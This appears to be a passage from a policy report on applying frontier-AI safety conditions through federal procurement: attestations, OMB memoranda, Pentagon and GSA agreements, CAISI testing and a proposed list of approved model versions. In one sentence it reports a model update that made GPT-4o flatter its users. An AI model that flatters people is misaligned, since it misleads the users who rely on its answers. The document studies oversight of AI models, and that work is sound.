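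A Lawfare article discusses what seems to be the order that followed. The order's framework for frontier models is voluntary, and the "access window", presumably the time the government gets with a model before release, shrank from 90 days to 30. The article argues that federal spending can still make the framework a condition of doing business with the government, without any law that mentions a licence. That argument is persuasive for a developer that sells directly to agencies, but weaker for one that sells through Cloud Provider C, unless the government applies the condition to the model as well as the seller.

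Godoy (2026) reported for Reuters on 11 May that one group had proposed mandatory requirements instead. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would lead their development, and a permanent office in the department would enforce them. The requirements would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models, or that earn at least $500 million a year from AI. Because they would be closer to regulation than to a contract term, they would apply to these developers even when agencies buy through resellers.

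| Proposal or rule | What it asks for | Kind of condition | Does it deal with indirect sales? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB's memorandum on unbiased AI (December 2025) | The developer's usage policy and its documents about the model | Product | Yes, but it leaves agencies to decide what to do |
| Hassett's suggestion (May 2026) | Proof of safety before release | Product | A rule on release would apply however agencies later bought the model |
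| The group's proposal in Godoy's report (May 2026) | Requirements for large developers | Probably conduct, with some product tests | It depends on the company's size, so the route wouldn't matter |
| The framework that Lawfare discusses (2026) | Government access to new models | Conduct | The article describes bilateral deals with individual vendors |
| GSA's clause (September 2026) | Notice of weakened guardrails | Continuing duty | Yes, but it flows down only to subcontractors that handle Government Data |
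| The federal secure-software form (2022–2026) | Secure development practices, and notice if they stop | Conduct and continuing duty | Yes for resold products, but not for components |

The three that explicitly cover intermediaries are mainly about neutrality, data and software security. None requires a developer to test for dangerous capabilities or follow a safety framework.

### A form that went past the reseller

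The secure-software form is the closest precedent for getting a statement from a company the agency has no contract with. In *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022), OMB's director told agencies to use only software whose producer could attest to following the government's secure development practices. This applied no matter who sold the software, and a reseller couldn't sign for the producer.

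This worked without a direct contract between the agency and the producer because OMB directed its order at agencies, not producers. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act requires each agency to protect its information and systems, and federal law lets OMB set security standards for them. Producers didn't have to sign, but an agency normally couldn't use a product without its producer's statement. A producer that couldn't attest to everything could instead explain what was missing, describe how it was reducing the risk and submit a plan for fixing it.

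A safety version would probably need a different legal basis. Protecting D's model weights is at least close to information security, but the model's potential to help someone make a pathogen has little to do with protecting A's files. OMB's memorandum on unbiased AI rests on an executive order, and a president could try the same approach for safety testing.

CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) require a signature from the producer's chief executive or an employee who can bind the producer. The signer states that, to the best of their knowledge, the producer "presently makes consistent use" of the listed practices, such as checking for security flaws before each release. Wilfully giving false information may be a crime. The statement also covers future versions until the producer tells agencies that its practices no longer conform. The form is short,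 and CISA estimated that the paperwork would take three hours and 20 minutes.

Much of this would suit a safety framework. D could state that it follows a framework with a particular date and promise to give notice if it stops. Without the date, D could weaken the framework the day before signing and its statement would still be true. D would remain free to stop following the framework, but A would be told and could then stop buying. That may be most of what an agency needs, though it does not protect people outside government who are exposed to the same model.

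### Why the form would have missed D

OMB's *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (Young, 2023) explained that agencies should collect a statement from the producer of the finished product, because that company was "best positioned to ensure its security". Agencies didn't have to collect one from the maker of any third-party component in the product.

If reseller R had sold developer D's own chatbot, D would have had to sign the form. In the document-review example, D's model would most likely have counted as a component, so only integrator I would have had to sign. If agency A had used D's model directly through cloud provider C's service, C might have been the only signatory, for the same reason.

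The exemption made some sense for ordinary code, because an integrator can scan a component for known flaws and replace it if necessary. The integrator can also replace a developer's AI model, but it can't scan the model's weights for the ability to plan a cyberattack. A safety form should therefore require the developer's signature, whatever product the model ends up in.

### Collecting the signatures

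Nobody seems to have published an official count of how many producers signed. The deadline for critical software was June 2024, and Federal Times' *Many software makers will miss Biden's cybersecurity deadline today* (2024) describes a survey that listed tight budgets, too few staff and ignorance of the rules as reasons for poor compliance. The survey was about readiness, so it can't show how many companies signed later.

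Agencies also struggled with the requirement. Joanne Woytek, who managed NASA's large government-wide technology contract, called the aim "admirable" but said it needed to be "scalable and doable", according to Bloomberg Law's *Newest Software Cybersecurity Rule Draws Jeers from Agencies* (2023). The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, asked OMB for one standard form for all agencies and suggested a pilot before the requirement took effect.

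Resellers' role was to pass along the producer's form. In a notice that the consultancy K&G reposted as *New Update in the Multiple Award Schedule GSA Interact Community*, GSA told schedule contractors to make sure the form was available for every software version on their contracts. If the producer had already posted the form publicly or sent it to CISA's repository, the reseller had to do nothing more for that version. This arrangement suits an AI supply chain because one signature can serve every reseller and agency, and D doesn't have to renegotiate its licence with C.

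Giving notice is harder. An earlier version of CISA's self-attestation form would have required software producers to notify "all impacted" agencies if their statement stopped being true. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form* reports that an industry coalition objected, because producers may not know which agencies use their software. The final form requires notice only to agencies that received the form from the producer. An AI developer may likewise not know which agencies use its model when they buy it through another company. The developer could instead post the notice in a central repository, if agencies had someone checking it.

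Frontier models would also involve far fewer signatories. The software form had to cover thousands of companies, whereas GSA's purchasing page features four leading developers. Even if agencies use models from a few dozen developers, one official could collect and read the statements.

### OMB makes the form optional

OMB withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026, when its director, Vought, rescinded both of Young's memoranda in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026). He called the process "unproven and burdensome", and thought it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security and ignored the danger from insecure hardware. The administration had already dropped a plan to write the collection process into the FAR, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

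Agencies may still use the form. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) explains that an agency can require a statement if it decides the risks justify one, but it is uncertain whether and how quickly agencies will develop their own procedures. A can therefore ask D for a signature, but other agencies may not. D had a strong reason to sign when agencies across the government couldn't otherwise use its product, but it has much less reason to sign for one document-review order.

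Vought's criticism also applies to a safety form. D could truthfully attest that it follows a weak framework, and A could file the statement without reading it. The software form partly addressed this problem by letting a producer submit an approved outside assessor's report instead of signing. For a safety framework, an agency would do better to ask for both the report and the signature, because the assessor can check what D has done and the signature covers what D will say later.

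The new policy kept one option that could help A track model versions. If an agency requires a software bill of materials for a cloud platform, Vought's memorandum tells it to ask for one that describes the live production environment. A could ask C, through R and I, to include the model's identifier in it.

### What M-26-04 obtains from developers

OMB's memorandum on unbiased AI, M-26-04, requires agencies to request information rather than a signature. For each language model purchase, the White House document lists four things that the agency must ask the vendor for:

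- the usage policy;
- a system card, or a similar document about the model or its data;
- guidance for users; and
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles.

Agencies must also ask about a model's development and operation when the model is part of another product, so this requirement covers A's order. If A needs more, it can ask for evaluation methods and results, and for details of any filters, prompts or fine-tuning that a vendor other than the developer has added. The request for those details goes to I, which can answer it without D.

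OMB expects companies closer to the developer to have more information when agencies buy through intermediaries, and tells agencies to "consider these nuances" when they apply the rules. But it doesn't specify what an agency should do if the developer won't cooperate. The agency could reject the product, or accept less documentation if it still had enough information to judge whether the model met the two principles. Agencies should also avoid, where practicable, forcing a vendor to disclose sensitive material such as the model's weights.

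Some of these documents are useful for assessing severe risks anyway. If D's system card reports dangerous-capability tests, A gets the results through R without a new promise from D. OMB also lets agencies use the documents to compare offers if the solicitation includes relevant evaluation factors, so A could favour a product whose model has a thorough test report.

Like the 2023 cybersecurity proposals, the memorandum uses the label "material to eligibility and payment". In the memorandum, the label is meant to let agencies terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. But in A's case the vendor is R, which can't correct D's model.

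The memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to follow it there. It expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### OneGov and the classified-network agreements

A direct agreement avoids most of these difficulties because the developer signs it. The buying agency may not need to negotiate its own, because GSA and the Pentagon sign agreements on behalf of the United States, and the text can cover other agencies. The buying agency would then depend on the official who manages the agreement to enforce it.

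GSA's OneGov deals come closest to covering every route, since the newer ones are meant to include orders through resellers and cloud marketplaces. But GSA and the developers have promoted them mainly as discounts, and a discount that is valid on a cloud marketplace doesn't show that the developer has promised anything about how it tests the model. I's product might also fall outside the deal, because A would be buying document-review software rather than ChatGPT.

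The Pentagon's agreements of 1 May 2026 are harder to assess. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists seven companies, and Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Oracle joined later the same day. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in a 6 July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the department had disclosed almost nothing about the terms beyond permission for "lawful operational use" on classified systems. She asked for the full text by 20 July and an explanation of any differences between the eight companies' terms (Warren, 2026). The terms that were public when she wrote don't show whether any developer made promises that apply on another company's cloud.

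OpenAI and Microsoft both signed, so the Pentagon may have contracts with both the developer and the host of the same model, which is much better than A's position. But OpenAI's agreement doesn't necessarily cover the copy that Microsoft runs, and Microsoft can't promise how OpenAI will test the next version. If the Pentagon used a ninth company's model on Microsoft's cloud, it might have no promise from that developer.

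On the public evidence, OpenAI's separate agreement of February 2026 is the most likely to still apply when another company supplies the model. According to Tillipman, OpenAI says it keeps control of access and monitoring and can run and update its own classifiers. Its later arrangement with Amazon reportedly lets it support the Pentagon under that agreement, but it is unclear how the two fit together. On the ordinary Bedrock service, AWS runs OpenAI's models and shares no prompts with OpenAI, so OpenAI couldn't monitor use in the way it describes. The classified service may work differently, but the Pentagon should want an explicit term on who does the monitoring.

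A direct agreement can also have weak remedies. Tillipman notes that OpenAI didn't identify the type of agreement it had signed. If it is an "other transaction", like Anthropic's 2025 agreement, the Contract Disputes Act doesn't apply. An agency that depends on a model also can't easily threaten to drop its developer for breaking a safety promise. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that military commanders relied on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic had told them to stop using it, the administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

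### Testing agreements with CAISI

CAISI's agreements cover testing models before release. *US relationship with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight* (Whitford, 2026) reports that the administration was expanding these voluntary assessments in early May 2026. *Commerce Cracks Frontier Models, Crowds Out Vendor Self-Audit*, a post on the little-known site AutoKaam, names Google, Microsoft and xAI as the companies with new agreements.

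This kind of test is useful to A whichever route A uses. If CAISI tested d-4-2026-08-15 and C serves the same weights, the finding about the model's capabilities should also apply to C's copy, though anything I has added could affect this. A would need to know that the test took place and, ideally, what the results were.

But this coverage exists because the model is the same, not because the agreement gives A any right to it. Letting CAISI test a model also doesn't commit the developer to holding it back if it does badly. Because the programme is voluntary, if a developer stopped cooperating, the government's main response would probably be to say so or to buy from someone else. It isn't established that CAISI's agreements address later use on other companies' clouds.

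### Cost, coverage and remedy

| | Cost | Coverage of D's model inside I's product on C's cloud | What happens if D doesn't do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published test of one version | The tester's work and D's cooperation | Yes, if C runs the same version | A can refuse to pay R, if the order makes the test a condition |
| D's attestation | A few hours of paperwork, plus the cost of the practices | Yes, if the form names the model's developer as signatory | A can stop buying; the government can pursue D if it lied |
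| Agreement between GSA and D | Negotiation with each developer | Only if the text includes other companies' services | The remedies in the agreement, if GSA chooses to use them |
| Defence agreement with D | Negotiation, security clearances and classified hosting | Not established for the May agreements | Possibly only the remedies the parties negotiated |
| CAISI testing agreement | Expert testers and early access to the model | The capability findings carry over, but A gets no promise | Probably no more than the end of cooperation |

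For most civilian agencies, an attestation looks like the better place to start. It takes little effort, the developer can sign it once, and the reseller can pass along a copy even if it has no power over the developer. OMB or GSA would have to request it on behalf of every agency. A direct agreement is worth the extra effort when an agency needs the developer to do something it might otherwise refuse, such as reporting unpublished dangers or keeping a version available while the agency tests its successor.

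GSA could add both to a OneGov renewal. The renewal would need to say that D's promises apply to every listed version an agency uses, including through another company's cloud or inside another company's product. D would get access to federal buyers in return, which helps show that the government gave something for the promise. As a remedy, GSA could stop new orders for an affected version on every route it controls.

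The developer may object that it can't answer for the cloud provider's filters or the integrator's software. That is reasonable, and its promise should cover only its own tests, release decisions, security and warnings. If the cloud provider keeps a copy of the model weights on its own servers, it would also need to sign a promise to protect them, because a thief could steal that copy even if the developer keeps its promise.

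## Could a list of approved models replace contract flowdown?

A government list of approved models could replace flowdown for conditions about a particular model version, such as which dangerous-capability tests it has passed. It would work less well for conditions about how Developer D behaves, because the government could drop D's models from the list but couldn't make D follow its safety framework. A listing would also show little about what Integrator I adds to the model.

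The government would publish a list identifying the model versions that have met its conditions, and every agency's contract would allow only those versions. Developer D would apply once for each version. Reseller R and Integrator I would check the list before delivering anything, and nobody would have to pass a safety clause through Cloud Provider C to D.

GSA's language-model clause already handles server security in much this way. R can look up C's authorisation on FedRAMP's public marketplace, so it doesn't have to negotiate with C about how C protects its data centres.

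A list of approved models also avoids a legal obstacle. The overhauled FAR stops agencies from requiring commercial subcontracts to include clauses that the FAR doesn't list. But a rule about which model versions R may deliver is a term of Agency A's contract with R, so R's suppliers don't have to accept it. R still has to find a product that complies.

### The contractors' suggestion

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement proposed a rough version of such a list in August 2026, in comments on a paragraph of GSA's June draft. That paragraph let contractors show due diligence either by flowing the clause down to the companies behind the model or by getting a signed attestation from each of them. The Coalition thought neither would work, because the major model companies sell on fixed terms and don't sign compliance statements for individual contracts.

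Its main request was to let contractors rely on documents these companies already publish, such as security certifications and terms of service. As an alternative, it suggested that GSA negotiate terms with the model companies it approves and put them on a list "for Contractors to consider".

The one-sentence suggestion leaves a lot open. The list would name companies, so a new model from an accepted company would presumably be acceptable on release, even if no one had tested it. The word "consider" suggests that contractors could still choose a company that wasn't on the list. The Coalition was commenting on a clause about data, so it probably wasn't thinking of tests for dangerous capabilities. It also has a stake in this, since a list would spare its members work and liability. Still, GSA does seem to be in a much better position than R to negotiate with D.

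GSA has already done something similar. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025) reports that GSA added the three companies to a list of approved AI vendors in August 2025. Agencies could then get the companies' tools through the Multiple Award Schedule on preset terms, instead of spending months negotiating their own. That list, too, named companies rather than model versions.

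Researchers and legislators have proposed controls that go much further than a purchasing list, mostly by restricting whether a model can be released at all. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) discussed licences for deploying frontier models. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system in 2023, and in 2025 they introduced a bill to bar companies from deploying advanced AI unless they took part in a testing programme at the Energy Department. Rules like these would apply to D however A bought the model, but they would also control D's sales to everyone else.

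### What do existing lists show?

FedRAMP's marketplace is the most useful precedent, because several companies that sell AI to agencies already use it. The programme dates from 2011, and Congress authorised it in late 2022 (Nextgov/FCW, *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year*, 2025). By March 2026 it listed 635 cloud services (FedRAMP, *Testing Readiness*, 2026).

A list entry identifies a service, which may contain several models. In autumn 2026 Perplexity, an AI search company, earned the first full certification at the middle security level under FedRAMP's new rules, according to MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification*. Perplexity's commercial product has let customers choose among several developers' models, so an entry for such a service may not show an agency which model produced an answer.

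FedRAMP (2026) requires cloud companies to apply for themselves, because an earlier practice of letting assessors apply for them caused confusion about who was responsible for the contents. Above the entry level, the company must also supply an independent assessment no more than three months old. A model list could copy both rules. D would then have to sign an application to the government even though it has no contract with A, and it couldn't leave the job to C.

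FedRAMP has become much faster. GSA (2025) reports that authorisations took over a year on average in mid-2024, and that FedRAMP completed 114 in fiscal year 2025 by July, more than double the number for the whole previous year. GSA estimates that authorisation takes about five weeks under a newer process called 20x, according to Nextgov/FCW. FedRAMP (2025) gives a figure of 30 days or less, but this is measured "from submission to authorization", which leaves out the months a company may spend preparing. The first entry-level certification under 20x came more than 17 months after the process was announced, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*.

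Withdrawing an entry can be fairly quick. On 7 July 2026 FedRAMP (2026) began testing whether providers answered its emergency emails. Providers of 652 services responded, but those of ten didn't, even after FedRAMP tried other contacts and asked the agencies using the services for help. It named the ten publicly and gave their providers until 4 August to submit a plan or face revocation the next day. An entry could end 29 days after the first unanswered email. The ten included services from large contractors such as Accenture Federal Services and CGI Federal, so even a large company's listing doesn't prove that anyone there is reading FedRAMP's messages.

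The Defense Department's approved products list covered equipment for military networks, such as switches and firewalls, and each entry named a particular software release. A vendor needed a sponsor within the department, and laboratories tested the release for security and compatibility with the department's other equipment. Testing commonly took several months.

Qualified products lists, under subpart 9.2 of the FAR, are older and cover products like lubricants and electrical connectors. A listed product has passed tests before anyone bids. Its listing can end if it stops meeting the specification or its maker stops producing it.

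Congress was worried that agencies would use such lists to protect favoured suppliers, so it limited them by statute. An agency must justify the testing requirement in writing, make it no more restrictive than the need requires, estimate the cost of testing, and re-examine the requirement within seven years. It must promptly give suppliers a chance to qualify and tell any that fail why. It can't reject a bidder just because its product isn't on the list if the bidder can show before the award that the product meets the standard, but it doesn't have to delay the purchase to give the bidder time to do so.

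Governments can also list what agencies may not buy. Supply-chain exclusion orders work this way, as the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic showed. Texas and New York were among the states that banned the Chinese app DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. A federal bill introduced that year, the No Adversarial AI Act, would have created a list of AI from foreign adversaries and a procedure for companies to get off it. A ban list can be quick to set up because nobody has to apply, but it permits everything it doesn't name, so an agency could keep using an untested model until someone found a reason to ban it.

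### A's order under flowdown

Suppose an agency requires that the developer has tested every version of its model for dangerous capabilities and that it follows its own safety framework. Suppose also, optimistically, that GSA has issued a deviation to allow such a clause, that the reseller, integrator and cloud provider each pass it on, and that the developer signs. If the developer refused instead, the agency would have only the reseller's promise.

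Next spring D replaces D-4, the model in A's document-review product, with D-5. D's promise covers D-5 from its first day, so A doesn't have to wait for approval. But unless D publishes its results, A can't tell whether D ran the tests.

Then a newspaper reports that D released D-5 without finishing the tests in its framework. D has broken its agreement with C, which may not want to sue a company whose models it sells. A can terminate its order with R, but if GSA's clause governs the termination, R's liability for decommissioning costs can't exceed 25% of the affected order, according to FedScoop. On a $300,000 order, that is $75,000. Every other agency that uses D-5 through an intermediary has to pursue its own prime contractor.

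### A's order under a list

Suppose instead that A's order permits only listed versions. D has applied with its test report for d-4-2026-08-15, and a government testing office has checked the report and listed the version.

R compares the list with I's request logs and finds that the product's fallback model, d-4-mini-2026-06-02, isn't on the list. I has to turn off the fallback or ask D to apply to have the smaller model listed too. Under flowdown, R might never have checked which models the product was using.

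D then announces that it will retire D-4 in 60 days. If it applies to list D-5 on the same day and the office takes five weeks, I has 25 days to test its product with D-5 and switch. If the office takes a year, I has to move to another developer's model, or A does without the product for about ten months. D can avoid this by applying before it announces the retirement, and it has good reason to, because agencies can't use D-5 until the model is listed.

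When the newspaper report appears, the office can act against D directly, without showing that A lost money or getting help from R, I or C. Removing D's models would stop new federal orders for them on every route that uses the list.

Removing all of D's models at once would probably be a mistake, though. D-4 passed its tests and hasn't changed, so if some agencies still use it, removing it immediately would disrupt their work for little benefit. The office could stop new orders for D-5, give existing users a few months to switch, and refuse further entries from D until an auditor has examined its testing. It should withdraw a version immediately only if it looks dangerous.

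FedRAMP already responds in stages. For one set of new rules, it will let services that miss the deadline keep their certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective action plan, and all agencies receive notice. After that it will revoke the certification. FedRAMP may also require a company under such a plan to delay significant changes or get them approved in advance (FedRAMP 2026). A testing office could impose the same condition on D, so that agencies received no new version until the office had looked at it.

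None of this would work against a breach of the framework unless following the framework were a condition of listing. D's application could include an attestation like the one OMB once required for software security. D could still give up its federal sales, and might do so if delaying a release would cost it more.

| | Flowdown | Approved-model list |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Stops at the first company that refuses the clause | Every route whose contracts use the list, if D applies |
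| Speed | Slow to negotiate, but D's promise then covers new versions at once | Each new version waits for a decision, for weeks or possibly a year |
| Burden | Each company negotiates with the next | D applies for each version, the government pays for an office, and R and I check entries |
| Remedy if D breaks its framework | Separate claims, each against the next company in the chain | D can lose new federal orders on every route, but pays no compensation |
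| Later changes by D | Covered by D's promise, which A may be unable to check | Covered only after a new entry |
| Changes by I | Covered if I promises to test them | Not covered |

### Would the list always be behind?

Anthropic's Claude Fable went from version 5 to 5.2 between June and November 2026, so a year-long review of Fable 5 would have ended after the model had at least two successors. A five-week delay is tolerable, and shorter than agencies often wait for a model to reach a government cloud region. But no testing office has shown that it can consistently evaluate frontier models for severe risks that quickly, and FedRAMP's reviewers check for something different.

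Provisional listing is the best answer to this. FedRAMP gave 26 companies limited pilot certifications while it was still writing the final rules, and agencies were already using Perplexity's service under one. FedRAMP's entry-level certification accepts a recent assessment from another security programme as the starting point. A model list could likewise admit D-5 for 90 days based on D's own test report, if the office had listed D-4 and D had no unresolved problems. The entry should expire automatically if independent testing isn't finished in time. Otherwise the office would be under pressure to keep the model listed, especially once many agencies were using it.

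The office would also have to decide which updates need a new entry. FedRAMP lets cloud companies make most significant changes without advance approval, according to its *Significant Change Notifications*. FedRAMP's 2025 standard calls a change "transformative" if it adds, replaces or removes major components, according to the National Law Review, and replacing D-4 with D-5 seems to fit that description. The newer rules require companies to list transformative changes in a quarterly report. The report also lists incidents and the agencies that use the service directly, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). A probably wouldn't appear in C's report, because I holds the account.

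That approach would be too relaxed for models. A cloud company can usually predict how replacing a database will affect its security, but even D may not know how new weights behave until it tests them. The OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter its users seemed minor and kept the same model name. So any change to the weights should require a new entry, while a change of hosting could require only a notice. Urgent repairs should be an exception. If D fixes a version that leaks documents, for example, the office should list the repaired version within a day and finish checking it afterwards.

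### Would large developers benefit most?

Government approval can be very hard on small companies. Irina Denisenko said in IT Brew's *Meet the startup helping businesses get FedRAMP certified* that FedRAMP certification would have taken five years for Class, the virtual-classroom company where she worked. Class bought a certified company instead. Denisenko now runs Knox Systems, which lets other companies run their software in its authorised environment, so she has an interest in describing the ordinary process as slow. But Knox has helped more than 50 companies since May 2025, which suggests that many would rather pay for a faster route.

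The problem is smaller for frontier models. Their developers already spend heavily on training, and most already test for dangerous capabilities, so applying would add relatively little to their costs. Contracts could allow less capable models without requiring them to be on the list. The qualified-products statutes offer another precedent. When fewer than two manufacturers qualify, the agency must pay for a small business's tests if the extra competition is likely to save more than the tests cost.

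Open-weight models need a different rule, because their developers may have no interest in applying. A strict copy of FedRAMP's ban on third-party applicants would keep these models off the list. The rule could instead let an integrator that wants to use an open-weight model apply and pay for the tests itself. The office would then have to list the version on its test results alone, without any promise about the developer's future behavior.

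The benefit of a list is clearer for small integrators. They can't persuade a model developer to sign a clause, but they can choose a listed model as easily as Palantir can. In GSA's first direct OneGov agreement with a small business, the company's platform lets agencies build applications with "approved AI models of their choice", according to MeriTalk's *GSA Strikes First OneGov Deal With Small Business for AI Platform*. A government list would define which models count as approved.

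### Could an administration use the list to punish a developer?

This seems the most serious objection. Excluding Anthropic took a presidential order, two designations and many separate instructions to agencies and contractors. With a mandatory list, one office could remove a developer from every purchasing route in an afternoon, and might describe the decision as technical.

The criteria could be political even if the office applied them honestly. GSA's clause already lets the government assess models for ideological content. The digital-rights group EPIC (2026), the Center for Democracy & Technology and two other organisations asked GSA to remove the "ill-defined" unbiased-AI principles from the June draft. GSA removed most of that language, but a future list could bring it back as a condition of entry.

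Published criteria would help if they were specific enough for an outsider to check. One such criterion is that the developer tested this version for its ability to help make biological weapons and an independent laboratory repeated the test. A requirement that the model be "neutral" would be too vague. The office should also give written reasons for refusing or removing a version, and let the developer reply before removal unless there is an immediate danger.

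Existing law may not give D a quick way to appeal a decision about the list. A bidder can protest the terms of a solicitation, but D isn't bidding when R sells the product. In *Percipient.ai v. United States* (2025), the full Federal Circuit held that only an actual or prospective bidder can bring such a protest, and ruled against a software company that wanted to supply a prime contractor. D might be able to sue in an ordinary federal court, as Anthropic did, but Anthropic's case took months. Any law creating the list should let a developer appeal to someone outside the testing office and set a short deadline for the decision.

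Even with these protections, a determined administration could tell agencies not to buy from D, but it would have a harder time presenting a political decision as the result of a safety test. Without the protections, A would probably be better off with flowdown, even though flowdown is weaker.

### What the integrator adds

A list of approved models can't show whether the integrator's system prompt or the way it splits documents has weakened the model's refusals, or whether the integrator kept the developer's filters on. The reseller could truthfully say that the product contains a listed model, and an official might take this to mean that the government had approved the whole product.

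Each entry should therefore describe the configuration the office tested, including the tools and safeguards. FedRAMP's 2026 rules introduce configuration guides for cloud services, according to Crowell &amp; Moring's *Time for a Change*, and a model's entry could come with a similar guide. If I departed from the guide, it would have to tell R.

The agency's order would still have to require a refusal test on the integrator's finished product. The office could list finished products as well as models, but it would soon have a backlog like FedRAMP's old one.

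### What legal authority would a list need?

Agency A could start on its own, without a new law, by writing in its order that R may deliver only versions on a published list, much as it might require equipment that meets a published standard. If A demanded a listed version before the award, that would probably be a qualification requirement, and the statutory limits would apply. Under an older part of the FAR, agencies also need a waiver before adding terms inconsistent with customary commercial practice to a commercial purchase.

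When a model must be on the list also affects competition. In July 2026 the Department of Veterans Affairs' *FedRAMP and Cloud Procurement Clarification* (2026) told officials that solicitations must not state or imply that a company needs existing FedRAMP certification to compete or win. A model list could likewise require an entry only before officials start using the product. R could then bid with D-5 while the office was still reviewing it, but would risk having nothing to deliver.

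GSA could add the requirement to all its own contracts through a class deviation, as it did with the language-model clause, but applying it permanently to all agencies would require formal rulemaking.

OMB could instead tell agencies to use only listed versions, but its information-security powers are as weak a basis for this as for a safety attestation. A 1949 law also lets the president set purchasing policies that promote economy and efficiency. When President Biden used this power to require federal contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19, courts disagreed about how far it extends, and a developer would surely cite the rulings against him.

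A statute would be much firmer. FedRAMP has one, and Schellman's *Navigating CMMC and FedRAMP Together* explains that FedRAMP's rules tie the label "FedRAMP Certified" to the statute's concept of authorisation. Under the same law, agencies must presume that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate, which discourages them from repeating it. For models, Congress would need to choose and fund a testing office, protect the trade secrets in applications, and set the grounds for removal and appeal. It would also have to decide whether the list binds the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. If they could ignore it, D could lose its place on the civilian list and still sell the same version for military use.
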